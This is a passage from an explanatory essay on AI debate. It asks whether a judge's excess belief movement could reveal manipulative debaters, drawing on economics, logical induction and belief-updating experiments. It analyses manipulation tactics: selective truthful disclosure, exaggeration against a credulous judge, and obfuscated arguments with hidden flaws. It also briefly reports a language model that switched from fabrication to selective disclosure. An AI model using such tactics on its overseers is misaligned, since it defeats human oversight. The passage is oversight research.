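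It stands out because the debaters are evenly matched. The next table shows the same credulous judge with different speakers. In the second row, B's debater is less persuasive, with an apparent likelihood ratio of 1.5. In the third, there is no opponent, as in consultancy. In the fourth, A's debater opens with a convincing lie and nothing said afterwards has any effect.

| Speakers | Credence in A | Movement | Uncertainty reduction | Excess movement | Average change toward speaker |
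|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal debaters | 0.50, 0.75, 0.50, 0.75, 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A's debater more persuasive | 0.50, 0.75, 0.67, 0.86, 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Consultant for A | 0.50, 0.75, 0.90, 0.96, 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.24 | −0.15 | 0.12 |
| One decisive lie for A | 0.50, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.11 |

This is a problem for the conjecture, because excess movement is largest when the two debaters cancel each other out and the judge ends up where they began. When one debater wins by being the better talker, most of it disappears. A lone persuader produces too little movement, because the judge grows certain in a few steps without turning back. Turn-by-turn persuasion experiments can show whether people behave this way. A single successful lie produces no excess movement, because the test can't detect any error in a belief change that starts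 from 0.5.

Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge a more general version of this weakness. Someone passes the test if their beliefs would be right for a different stream of evidence from the one they saw. They add that an observer who later learns the truth can catch many of these cases by adding it to the end of the belief trajectory. For the judge who believed the lie, that would mean a final drop from 0.95 to 0. But overseers who need debate often won't have the truth to add.

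### Why the judge should not follow the speaker

The last column of the table is positive in every row. For an ideal judge, it would average zero over many debates, because the judge would already expect each speaker to present the best case available.

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example of how large the difference can be. A politician wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage coincided with higher or lower productivity. Of 40 known increases, 32 point one way and 8 the other, but the politician doesn't know which way the 32 point. Two economists who know every case argue opposite sides, and each must supply four supporting examples, which the politician checks.

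Both economists can always find four examples, so an ideal politician learns nothing from seeing them and keeps a credence of 0.5. A credulous politician treats the first four as a random sample from the 40. There are 35,960 ways to choose four cases from 32, but only 70 from 8, so the sample seems to favour the first economist's side by 514 to 1. The politician's credence jumps to 0.998. When the second economist supplies four examples, the credence falls back to 0.5. Every example was genuine and relevant, and the politician checked them all.

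Heckett and Conitzer's remedy is to make the task harder in an arbitrary way. The politician could say they prefer examples from countries with seven-letter names. The length of a country's name has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with more examples is more likely to have one that fits. In a simple version, the politician ranks all the cases at random and asks each economist for the highest-ranked one on their side. The side with 32 cases has the top-ranked case 80% of the time. An ideal politician's credence in the side that produced it then rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so movement is 0.09 and uncertainty falls by the same amount.

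We should thus expect speaker-following if judges neglect selection, and experiments on how people read selected evidence can test whether they do. Speaker-following doesn't prove manipulation, since a judge who underestimates the debaters' skill also drifts toward whoever is speaking. If the judge overestimates their skill, each speech is weaker than expected and the judge drifts away from the speaker. Two equally manipulative debaters could therefore produce positive, negative or no speaker-following, depending on how skilled the judge expected them to be.

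Listeners' credulity also affects what speakers say. *Network-Induced Strategic Communication in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) models people who state opinions on a social network to influence others. If listeners take messages at face value, a speaker's best strategy is to exaggerate, up to the most extreme message available. If listeners allow for the speaker's motives, the speaker sends messages that reveal only a range for the true opinion. Debaters who train against a credulous judge would have a similar reason to exaggerate. If they raised the apparent likelihood ratio of each speech from 3 to 9, the judge's credence would alternate between 0.5 and 0.9, and movement over four speeches would rise from 0.25 to 0.64.

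### Four cases

The debaters may be honest or manipulative, and the judge may be ideal or flawed (in reasoning or in beliefs about the debaters), which makes four combinations.

| | Ideal judge | Flawed judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest speakers** | No trace on average | Too much or too little movement, depending on the judge's error |
| **Manipulative speakers** | No trace on average | Large swings if the speakers are evenly matched; little or no excess movement if one of them dominates |

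False alarms arise mainly when the speakers are honest but the judge is flawed. In an example from Augenblick and Rabin, a person with a belief of 0.2 receives a neutral hint that is right 80% of the time. An ideal reasoner moves to 0.5 or 0.06, depending on the hint. Someone who overreacts by squaring the hint's likelihood ratio moves to 0.8 or 0.02. The expected excess movement from that one honest hint is 0.04, about twice as much as in the whole debate above that the better talker won. The beliefs of people who underreact to hints, or who give too much weight to their prior beliefs, move too little.

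Excess movement can sometimes distinguish the two columns of this table, but the conjecture requires it to distinguish the rows. To do that in the right-hand column, an overseer would have to know how much the judge's beliefs move when the speakers are honest and look for movement beyond that. In the left-hand column, no test of the martingale property can distinguish the rows, because the property holds in both.

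### Telling part of the truth

Many debate rules try to prevent lying, for instance by marking genuine quotations, but they don't prevent a debater from choosing which true facts to present. *Verification Required* (2026), a study of persuasion between language models, reran one pairing under a disclosure rule, with a version of Grok as the persuader and a version of GPT-5 as the listener. Under the rule, the persuader largely stopped making things up and instead revealed only favourable attributes.

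A famous argument in economics suggests that omission should fail. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, trace it to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. Suppose sellers can prove how good their products are or stay silent, but can't lie. The seller of the best product will prove its quality. The seller of the second-best product then has the best product among those who remain silent, and so gains by proving its quality too. The same reasoning applies to each next-best seller, until buyers can infer from silence that a product is the worst. This is called unraveling, and it requires buyers who draw the right conclusion from silence.

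Unraveling also requires that the seller benefits from each small improvement in the buyer's opinion. This is true if the buyer chooses how much to buy. Titova and Zhang point out that if the buyer only chooses whether to buy, a good seller may not mind being grouped with somewhat worse ones, as long as the buyer says yes. A debater rewarded for each extra point of the judge's credence is like the first kind of seller. In the 2018 proposal for AI debate, the judge just picks a winner, so the debaters are like the second kind.

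When the judge's decision is yes-or-no, telling part of the truth can work as well for the prosecutor as the investigation does. Suppose there are ten equally likely kinds of case, and the defendant is guilty in three of them. The prosecutor knows which kind the case is and can prove any true statement about it. Whenever it is true, the prosecutor proves that the case is one of six kinds, the three guilty ones and three particular innocent ones. The judge's credence in guilt then rises to 0.5, and the judge convicts. In the other four kinds of case, the prosecutor can't prove this, and the judge correctly infers innocence. The judge again convicts 60% of the time, with movement of 0.06 and no excess. Titova and Zhang show that when the receiver has two options and there are enough possible states of the world, a persuader limited to true statements generally does as well as one who can commit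 to an investigation in advance.

### Adding an opponent

A defence lawyer who knew the same facts would defeat this strategy by proving the defendant's innocence in each of the three innocent cases. The hope behind debate is that an opposing debater will do the same. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examine when competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They find that a judge who is well informed and understands the parties' motives may not need competition, and that competition isn't generally enough for a judge who lacks these advantages. But the judge needs less prior knowledge and less strategic sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, as they are by design in debate.

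*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) gives a stronger result for persuaders who choose which investigations to run. When there are two possible answers and the persuaders' interests are zero-sum, the judge learns the truth in every equilibrium, unless the persuaders don't care what the judge learns.

The prosecutor example shows why. Either side can guarantee a conviction rate of 30% by choosing an investigation that reveals everything, so neither can do better than that in equilibrium. Suppose the defence's evidence clears only some innocent defendants, and the judge's credence in guilt is at least 0.1 for everyone else. The prosecutor can then choose a test that incriminates all of the guilty and one in nine of the innocent. Incriminating evidence from this test has a likelihood ratio of 9, which raises even a credence of 0.1 to 0.5, so the judge convicts every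 guilty defendant and a ninth of the innocent ones who weren't cleared, for a conviction rate above 30%. The defence can prevent this only by clearing every innocent defendant.

When both sides compete in this way, the judge's credence goes from 0.3 to 1 or to 0. Expected movement is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, compared with 0.06 when the prosecutor acts alone. Neither trial has any excess movement, but an overseer who looked at movement without subtracting the fall in uncertainty would be more suspicious of the trial that reached the truth.

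These results assume that the speakers can prove a great deal. Ravindran and Cui find that if the persuaders have only a very limited set of investigations to choose from, zero-sum competition can leave the judge with less information than a single persuader would. Real debates have tight limits too. For instance, the quotation limit in the experiment by Michael and colleagues may leave a debater too little room to quote all the context that the opponent left out.

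The judge's accuracy also depends on the cost of lying. In *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021), two equally informed speakers with conflicting interests can misreport the facts, at a cost that rises with the size of the lie. If the cost is high enough to deter lying, the judge can always make the right choice. At lower costs, the judge may get conflicting advice and choose wrongly. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) uses a similar model with no limit on what the speakers can report, so any information fails to reach the judge only because of the speakers' incentives and the cost of lying.

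Competition may also do little to protect a credulous audience. Ispano and Schwardmann (2016), in *Competitive pricing and quality disclosure to cursed consumers*, model buyers who fail to draw conclusions from what sellers leave out. Neither competition between firms nor the presence of more sophisticated buyers necessarily protects them. Debaters have a stronger motive than firms to expose each other's omissions, so the result may not fully carry over to debate. But that motive depends on the debaters' interests actually being opposed. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) extends debate to several AI systems that may share some goals, and relaxes the zero-sum condition by requiring only that the misaligned parts of their goals roughly offset one another.

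Even when the speakers are strictly opposed, theory allows very different outcomes. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) finds that when a manager consults opposed parties in turn and in public, there is always an equilibrium in which everyone does as well as if the manager knew the truth. That arrangement is close to a debate. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) considers the worst equilibrium and finds that the judge does no better than by ignoring the transcript. Economists call this babbling. The speakers want only to persuade, so their messages carry no information. An ideal judge who hears such a debate stays at 0.5 throughout, while the credulous judge goes to 0.75 and back twice.

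## Can a sound argument move a judge back and forth?

Every speech so far has supplied evidence, whether a quotation, a test result or a set of examples. Many speeches in real debates supply no evidence. The debater may only point out what follows from facts the judge already has.

A perfect reasoner would learn nothing from such a speech. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, because in logic any statement implies a true one. Under the laws of probability, a claim is at least as probable as whatever implies it. So if the digit is a 7, a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2. Philosophers call such a reasoner logically omniscient. In a debate about a calculation whose inputs everyone accepts, a logically omniscient judge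 would start with a probability of 0 or 1 and never move.

Real judges don't know the digit, and they can rightly change their minds by thinking for longer, without observing anything new. This kind of uncertainty is called logical uncertainty. If we separate information from rhetoric by comparing real judges with a logically omniscient one, a valid proof counts as rhetoric, because it moves only the real judges. The comparison has to be with a judge who can't work everything out but makes good use of the thinking they can do.

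### An error that isn't one

Suppose the question is whether a footbridge can carry a certain load. A's debater says yes and submits a forty-step calculation based on tests of ten steel samples. B's debater accepts the data but objects to step 17, which averages ten squared deviations by dividing their sum by nine, which looks like a mistake. A's debater replies that nine is correct because the deviations are from the average of the same ten samples, so dividing by ten would understate the spread.

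The judge can't check forty steps but has seen many such calculations, and about 80% of them were right. For simplicity, assume the bridge is safe exactly when the calculation is right. B's debater can find something that looks like an error in 90% of wrong calculations and 10% of right ones. After an objection, A's debater has a convincing reply for 90% of right calculations and 5% of wrong ones.

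The judge's odds on A start at 4 to 1. The objection is nine times as likely if the calculation is wrong, so the odds fall to 4 to 9. The reply is eighteen times as likely if it is right, so they rise to 8 to 1. The credence goes

0.80, 0.31, 0.89.

Movement is 0.58, while uncertainty falls by only 0.06. Yet nobody has manipulated the judge, who made both changes for good reasons.

This double swing is rare, though. In 74% of debates, B's debater finds nothing to object to, and the judge's credence rises to 0.97. In 18%, B's debater raises an objection that gets no convincing reply, and the credence ends at 0.04. The double swing happens in the remaining 8%. The average final credence is still 0.80, and excess movement averages zero. Knowing how often each kind of argument turns out to be right is enough for the martingale property to hold, even though this judge isn't logically omniscient.

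### Why the lead can change with every reply

In a game of alternating moves, looking one move deeper can reverse the assessment. Suppose White's queen takes a pawn that a Black rook defends from the back rank. One move deep, White is a pawn ahead. Two moves deep, the rook has taken the queen and White is losing badly. Three moves deep, White's rook gives checkmate on the rank that the Black rook left. For this reason, many chess programs follow a series of captures to its end before scoring the position.

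Debate has a similar structure. An objection stands unless a reply defeats it, and the reply stands unless something defeats it in turn. Whoever made the last unanswered point is ahead, so a judge who scored every speech as if the debate had just ended would jump between 0 and 1.

A better judge allows for replies that haven't come yet. Suppose that after any speech, the other side has a relevant reply with probability r, and that if it has none, the last speaker is right. Let s be the probability that the last speaker is right. The last speaker is wrong only if there is a reply and the reply stands, so

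s = 1 − rs, which gives s = 1/(1 + r).

While replies keep coming, the judge's credence alternates between s and 1 − s.

| Chance of a reply (r) | Credence in the last speaker's side (s) | Size of each swing | Chance of six replies in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.006% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 26% |
| 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 74% |

These figures match Davis's limit on alternating changes exactly, so no ideal judge could make swings of these sizes more often.

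Two capable AI systems that can nearly always find something to say belong in the bottom row. A judge who knows that they can nearly always reply should hardly change their belief after any one speech. Sound arguments can therefore reverse the lead repeatedly, but a judge whose belief swings widely after almost every speech, across many debates, is failing to expect the next reply.

### A standard for limited judges

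Garrabrant and colleagues propose a general standard for a reasoner that can't work everything out. They treat its credences as prices in a market. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true, so a credence of 0.7 means that anyone can buy or sell a share for 70 cents. Traders see the prices so far and must use an efficient (polynomial-time) computation to decide what to buy and sell. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction, such as mathematicians publishing checked proofs, reveals which claims are true.

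A trader exploits the market if it can gain without limit while risking only a limited loss. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm for such a reasoner exists. The older "Dutch book" standard rules out beliefs that would lead someone to accept a combination of bets that is sure to lose, but logical induction allows inconsistencies that are too hard for an efficient trader to exploit.

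A logical inductor's credence in any fixed claim must eventually settle down. The credence acts as a price at which traders can buy and sell the claim. If it kept falling below 0.3 and rising above 0.7, a trader could buy low, sell high and make at least 40 cents each time, and logical inductors rule out this kind of unlimited profit.

The martingale property still holds approximately, a result Garrabrant and colleagues call "no expected net update". Over time, the inductor's current probability for a claim gets closer to its expectation of the probability it will assign later.

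Traders could also exploit a judge who moves toward whoever spoke last. The credulous judge went from 0.5 to 0.75 whenever A's debater spoke, so a trader could buy shares in A just before each of those speeches and sell them just after, making 25 cents a share each time without understanding the debate. A logical inductor that judged an endless series of debates would have to lose this habit. Traders couldn't profit this way from the footbridge judge, because someone who buys at 0.31 sells at 0.89 if a convincing reply comes and at 0.04 if it doesn't, and breaks even on average.

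This standard is limited because it applies only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and their guarantees come with poor bounds on how long learning takes. A logical inductor could swing with each speaker through its first thousand debates and still meet the standard. So the theory supports averaging over many debates but gives no cutoff for calling a single trajectory suspicious.

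### Changing your mind without new evidence

On the usual Bayesian account in philosophy, a person changes their mind by becoming certain of some observation and adjusting their other beliefs to fit. It is hard to identify that observation when a judge looks at step 17 for a minute and starts to think it might be all right.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued that there needn't be one. Someone who sees a cloth in dim light may become 80% sure that it is red without being certain of any fact that would justify exactly 80%. Jeffrey's rule says how to adjust other beliefs after a shift like this. If the credence in S changes to c, the new credence in A is

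c × P(A | S) + (1 − c) × P(A | not S).

Suppose the judge thinks the bridge is 95% likely to be safe if step 17 is right, and 40% likely if the step is wrong. If the judge thinks for a minute and decides the step is 60% likely to be right, the judge's credence that the bridge is safe becomes 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.73.

The rule keeps the 95% and the 40% fixed. Jeffrey's wider view, radical probabilism, lets them change too, since the judge might also realise that an error in step 17 would matter less than it seemed. *Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo, 2026) defends a version of this for cases where learning that something is true also changes people's view of what makes it true.

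The martingale property still constrains a judge with this much freedom, as a betting argument shows. Suppose a judge's credence in A is 0.5 and the judge expects it to average 0.6 tomorrow. A bookmaker sells the judge, for 60 cents, a ticket that will pay tomorrow's credence in dollars, and buys from the judge, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if A is true. Tomorrow the bookmaker pays out on the first ticket and sells the second back to the judge for the same amount. The bookmaker keeps 10 cents whatever tomorrow's credence is.

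Radical probabilists usually apply this only to changes that the judge would accept as good reasoning. Someone who expects a drug to make them sure of A has no reason to be surer of A today. Similarly, a judge who expects that a debater will probably talk them into A could sensibly stay at 0.5 beforehand. The judge's mistake would be giving in later.

### When the evidence is ambiguous

In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) goes further and argues that a predictable change in belief can itself be rational. In his example, Haley has seven seconds to decide whether a string of letters and blanks, such as P_A_ET, can be completed to make an English word. She knows that a fair coin decided whether she got a string with a solution (heads) or one without (tails).

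Haley can be certain of heads if she thinks of "planet", but if she finds nothing, she can't tell how doubtful to be, because she may be missing an obvious word. Dorst calls evidence ambiguous when it is rational to be unsure what the rational credence is. In a simple model, Haley finds half of the words that exist, and when she misses one, the letters still look slightly word-like to her.

| Case | Probability | Rational credence in heads |
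|---|---|---|
| No word | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| A word she misses | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| A word she finds | 1/4 | 1 |

In every row her credence moves from 0.5 toward the truth, so the search can only make her more accurate. Yet her credence rises to 0.58 on average. Dorst proves that if people could always be sure what the rational credence was, any update they should expect to improve their accuracy would have to satisfy the martingale property. When the evidence is ambiguous, an update can violate that property even though they should expect it to improve their accuracy.

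Dorst also ran an experiment. People whose puzzles had solutions if a coin landed heads ended with an average credence in heads of 57.7%, and people whose puzzles had solutions if it landed tails ended with 36.3%. The gap was much smaller when participants saw marbles drawn from urns, which gave evidence that was sometimes weak but not ambiguous. The experiment shows that beliefs drift in the predicted direction, but not that the drift is rational.

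Dorst suggests that arguments can persuade predictably by making the evidence for their own side less ambiguous than the evidence against it. If so, a rational judge might drift a little toward whoever is speaking, and some drift of this kind would not indicate manipulation. Haley's drift is 0.08, about a third of the credulous judge's 0.25.

A standard Bayesian would say that Haley learns only whether she found a word. Her credence should then rise to 1 a quarter of the time and fall to 1/3 otherwise, which averages 0.5. Dorst replies that this ignores the hint of word-likeness, and that using the hint makes her more accurate when she misses a word. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, an online essay, answers that Haley should treat the hint like any other observation. If she has an estimate of how often puzzles that feel word-like to her have solutions, she can update on the feeling,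 and the drift disappears. On this view, the ambiguity lies in her unclear starting beliefs, and a predictable shift is a sign of a flaw in her reasoning.

A comment under the essay proposes a bet to settle the matter. With the numbers in the table, the bettor would buy a ticket on heads from Haley for 50 cents and also pay her 42 cents now for a ticket on tails that she would hand over after the search. Together the tickets cost 92 cents and are certain to pay $1. But Haley can refuse to sell the tails ticket for 42 cents, because she thinks it is worth 50 cents today, whatever price she expects to put on it later.

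She is more exposed to losses if, like a debate judge, she reports her credence before and after every search and has to trade at those prices. A trader who buys heads before each search and sells afterwards loses money whenever there is no word, but makes about 8 cents a search on average. Someone who did hundreds of these puzzles and learned the answers would notice the drift and correct for it. Dorst's argument is therefore more convincing for a judge new to debate than for an experienced one who gets feedback.

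Dorst also shows that the drift can build up. If Haley does many searches and forgets each puzzle afterwards, she can become almost certain that most of the coins landed heads, and she could have predicted this at the start. Before each search, she should expect it to make her more accurate about the coins, but she should not expect this of the whole series. Dorst accepts that this result needs a weaker standard of rationality, which requires only expected accuracy on the question the person cares about and so permits forgetting the rest.

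### Flaws that nobody can find

In the footbridge debate, B's debater could usually find the error when there was one. But a dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains a mistake without either side knowing where it is. Barnes and Christiano, who ran debate experiments with human participants at OpenAI, described this in 2020 and called it the obfuscated arguments problem.

For example, suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges and says that none contains a factor. If the opponent disputes one range, the debater divides it into a thousand smaller ones and makes the same claim about those. The opponent may know that the number isn't prime, since quick tests can show this without revealing the factors. But the opponent has to pick a range to dispute,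 and will almost certainly pick one that has no factor in it. In this case the opponent could show the judge the quick test, but many questions have no such test.

An opponent's failure to find a flaw is weaker evidence for an argument than it seems. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and each is independently 99% likely to be right. The chance that they are all right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the opponent challenges one step and it survives, the chance rises only to 0.99⁹⁹, still about 37%. A judge who treats each failed challenge as strong evidence for the whole argument will become far too confident.

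The judge's credence should depend on how easily a debater could produce such an argument for a false answer. If that is as easy as producing one for a true answer, hearing the argument should not change the judge's credence, just as the politician learned nothing about the minimum wage from four genuine examples from each economist. But some true answers can only be supported by long arguments, and a judge who ignores every long argument will never accept them. Barnes and Christiano had no general solution.

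Neither kind of judge would swing. The one who recognizes the tactic stays at 0.5, and the one who is fooled by it might go to 0.9 and stay there, because the opponent has nothing specific to say.

### Predicting where a belief will settle

AI safety via market making, a proposal by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, trains a model to predict the answer a human judge will give once further arguments stop changing their mind. Given a yes-or-no question, this model, the predictor, estimates the probability that the judge will eventually say yes. A second model, the adversary, writes the argument that will change this estimate the most. The predictor reads the argument and makes a new estimate, and the cycle repeats. At the end, the judge reads all the arguments and answers the question, and the predictor learns from that answer. After training, developers discard the adversary and keep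 the predictor.

The first model's prediction is like a market price, and the adversary is like a trader who profits by moving it. If the prediction is stable, the adversary can find no argument that would move it. A fully trained predictor should already have accounted for every argument the adversary could find, so its prediction would stay the same even on a question where the human would go back and forth for hours.

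This scheme rewards the adversary for moving beliefs, so one that planned ahead could get more reward by releasing information in tiny pieces. Hubinger therefore requires an adversary that optimizes only for the next change. Even then, training may never reach the stable point. Suppose the question is how many of 100 coins show heads, and the human sees one coin per argument and assumes that half of the unseen coins are heads. Each coin shown moves the human's estimate by half a coin. Once the predictor gives the true count from the start, its answer doesn't move and the adversary gets no reward. The adversary would do better to show coins at random and sometimes stay silent, so that the predictor can't predict the human's final estimate. Hubinger replies that an adversary that optimizes only for the next change would not adopt this strategy.

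Some beliefs also take far too long to settle. Someone asked in 1690 whether liberal democracy was a good idea would have needed arguments that people were still developing centuries later. And a belief can settle on the wrong answer. Hubinger accepts that some false arguments may remain more convincing than any true one, even after the human has heard every reply.

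## How much do beliefs swing when nobody is persuading?

Even if no debater tried to mislead them, judges' beliefs would probably swing more than an ideal judge's. People make mistakes with evidence even when nobody is arguing with them, such as when they follow the news or guess which deck a card came from. An overseer needs to know how much those mistakes move beliefs before blaming any swing on rhetoric.

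### Forecasters and betting markets

Some of the best evidence comes from a forecasting study that ran from 2011 to 2014. Its organisers recruited volunteers through professional societies, research centres and alumni associations, asked them to estimate the chances of geopolitical events, and encouraged them to revise their estimates. They paid people for taking part but not for accuracy. Augenblick and Rabin analysed 593,218 estimates by 3,408 forecasters about 291 events.

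On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell, and 64% of them had positive excess movement. For these figures, Augenblick and Rabin added the actual outcome to the end of each trajectory. Without it, beliefs moved 32% more than uncertainty fell. The 32% figure is the better comparison for debate, where overseers usually have no known answer to add.

Excess movement was also a stable trait of individual forecasters. Those whose beliefs moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second half. The correlation was 0.23 across all forecasters and 0.71 among those who made more estimates than average, whose scores depend less on chance. If debate judges differ in the same way, a debater could look manipulative only because their judges change their minds a lot.

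Nobody in the study argued with the forecasters, but they presumably read politicians and columnists who were trying to persuade them. Some of the 20% could therefore be due to persuasion, so the figure is an imperfect baseline.

Betting markets come much closer to the ideal. On Betfair, a British exchange, people bet against each other at agreed odds that imply a probability. Augenblick and Rabin examined more than seven million transactions there during nearly 300,000 sporting events. The implied probabilities moved 4.6% more than uncertainty fell, or 1.2% more excluding very small trades. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that combining many people's beliefs may dampen the excess movement of individuals, but a single debate judge's beliefs are not combined with anyone else's.

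They also tested a program from the baseball website Fangraphs, which estimates each team's chance of winning from past games in similar situations. Its estimates moved 7% less than uncertainty fell. Even so, a single home run in 2008 raised its estimate of one team's chance from 26.8% to 59.6%.

### Rounding and random error

Measured movement includes reporting errors as well as changes of mind. Suppose a judge's true credence goes 0.54, 0.56, 0.54, 0.56, and the judge rounds to the nearest tenth, reporting 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.6. True movement is 3 × 0.02² = 0.0012, while measured movement is 3 × 0.1² = 0.03, or 25 times as much. Rounding can also hide movement. A judge who alternates between 0.46 and 0.54 will report 0.5 every time.

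These effects largely cancel out unless the rounding is coarse. Augenblick and Rabin simulated an ideal reasoner who receives 20 hints, each right three-quarters of the time, and then learns the answer. Rounding to the nearest 5% left the ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction almost exactly at 1, and rounding to the nearest 10% raised it to 1.09. With stronger or weaker hints, rounding to the nearest 5% sometimes raised and sometimes lowered the ratio.

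Random errors add the same expected excess movement for every speech, so their effect grows with the length of the debate. Errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 add 0.02 over four speeches. Over forty speeches they add 0.2, which could almost double an ideal judge's expected movement.

Random error is unlikely to explain the forecasters' results. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that the errors would need a standard deviation of 13 percentage points for beliefs near 50%, so someone who believed 50% would often report less than 37% or more than 63%. They add that if people's real opinions fluctuate this much at random, the fluctuation is itself a failure to reason ideally.

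### Errors that cause too much or too little movement

An ideal reasoner multiplies the current odds by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence. Augenblick and Rabin model common errors by raising one of these two numbers to the wrong power:

new odds = (current odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β.

An ideal reasoner has α = 1 and β = 1. The table extends the earlier example, in which a person with a credence of 0.2 in an answer receives one hint that is right 80% of the time.

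| Error | Credence after a hint for the answer | Credence after a hint against it | Expected excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Overreaction (β = 2) | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Neglect of the prior (α = ½) | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Underreaction (β = ½) | 0.33 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| Confirmation bias (α = 2) | 0.20 | 0.02 | −0.08 |

Someone who neglects the prior partly forgets why they held their earlier belief, so their credence keeps moving back toward 0.5. The credence of someone who overreacts also tends to move back toward 0.5, because a hint that contradicts their belief has more room to move it than one that confirms it. Confirmation bias has the opposite effect. In the last row, a hint that should raise the person's credence to 0.5 leaves it at 0.2.

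Slight forgetting has a surprisingly large effect. In the simulation with 20 hints, the beliefs of people who forgot slightly (α = 0.85) moved 66% more than their uncertainty fell, compared with 16% more for people who overreacted by a similar amount (β = 1.15). Under those conditions, an α of about 0.9 or a β of about 1.2 would be enough to produce excess movement like the forecasters'.

Forgetting also enlarges swings in a debate. Suppose two honest debaters alternate, and each speech contains a fact with a likelihood ratio of 3 in the speaker's favour. A judge who weighs everything correctly alternates between 0.50 and 0.75, as in the earlier example of evenly matched debaters. If the judge has α = ½, the credence goes

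0.50, 0.75, 0.37, 0.70, 0.33.

Movement rises from 0.25 to 0.45, although the speeches are the same.

In the extreme case, α = 0 and the judge remembers only the latest piece of evidence. Augenblick and Rabin point out that such a person can still be well calibrated, meaning that things they call 80% likely happen 80% of the time. An overseer who checked only calibration would find nothing wrong with a judge whose beliefs swung throughout the debate.

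A researcher can tell these errors apart by comparing people with an ideal reasoner who has seen the same evidence. In the long run, people who neglect the prior shift their beliefs more than the ideal reasoner and end up less certain, while people who overreact shift more and end up more certain. People who underreact shift less and end up less certain, while people with strong confirmation bias shift less and end up more certain. This comparison requires knowing how an ideal reasoner would respond to each piece of evidence, which is possible with cards but rarely with speeches.

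### Weak evidence and strong evidence

For decades, laboratory experiments mostly found that people underreact to evidence. In a review of 21 papers in which people draw conclusions from simple signals, such as a chip drawn from one of two bags, the economist Daniel Benjamin concludes that underreaction is by far the dominant error. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, noticed that when these experiments gave people a single signal, it was always at least 60% reliable. They suspected that people overreact to weaker signals.

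Five hundred participants were told that a computer had picked a green or a purple deck with equal probability. One deck had more spades and the other had more diamonds, with the more common suit making up the same share of each deck. Participants knew how many cards of each suit were in both decks, saw one card from the chosen deck, and estimated the probability that it came from each. The card's reliability, which is the share of the more common suit, ranged from about 50.5% to 95.3%.

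Almost everyone moved their beliefs in the right direction. But participants treated the weakest signals as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong as they were. They overreacted to signals less than about 64% reliable and underreacted to more reliable ones. On the curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to the results, a card that is 55% reliable moves the average person's belief from 0.5 to about 0.565, and a card that is 90% reliable moves it only to about 0.83.

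Their explanation is that people can see which way the evidence points but have only a rough idea of its strength, so they treat everything as closer to medium strength than it is. The pattern was stronger among people with lower scores on a short reasoning test and weakened with practice, which supports this explanation. But participants didn't overreact to obviously worthless evidence. When both decks had the same composition, 96% of answers were exactly 50%.

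The pattern also appears outside card games. In another experiment, 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning as a game went on. They overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth, which are much stronger evidence. Betfair's prices also move too much early in games and too little late in them. Augenblick and Rabin's figures are therefore nearly equal partly because opposite errors cancel out.

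This predicts that a debate judge's beliefs will move too much when the case consists of many weak points. Suppose two honest debaters take turns making 20 points in total, each with a reliability of 55%, and the points cancel out. An ideal judge moves between 0.50 and 0.55, for a total movement of 20 × 0.05² = 0.05. A judge who follows the fitted curve moves between 0.50 and 0.565, for a total of about 0.08.

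Suppose each debater makes one point that is 90% reliable. An ideal judge goes from 0.50 to 0.90 and back, a movement of 0.32. A judge who follows the fitted curve goes from 0.50 to 0.83 and back, a movement of 0.22. So a long exchange of minor points between honest debaters could look more suspicious than a debate decided by a few strong quotations.

This prediction depends on whether debaters make their points separately or together. In an earlier, 2022 version of the paper, Augenblick and colleagues describe a further test in which participants reacted less to three cards shown at once than to a single card that supplied the same total evidence. A judge might therefore overreact to ten weak points spread over ten speeches, but give them less weight if they all came in one speech.

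Other studies differ on whether to expect underreaction or overreaction. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2024) found that people given the same information underreacted when inferring a hidden fact and overreacted when revising a forecast. A debate judge who has to decide what happened in a story is inferring a fact, so the forecasters' 20% may be too high a baseline. But *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) proposes a model that predicts overreaction in complex environments, so judges may overreact in a debate about a long story.

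### Asking for a belief after every item

A belief trajectory exists only if someone keeps asking the judge for a credence, and the asking can itself change what the judge believes.

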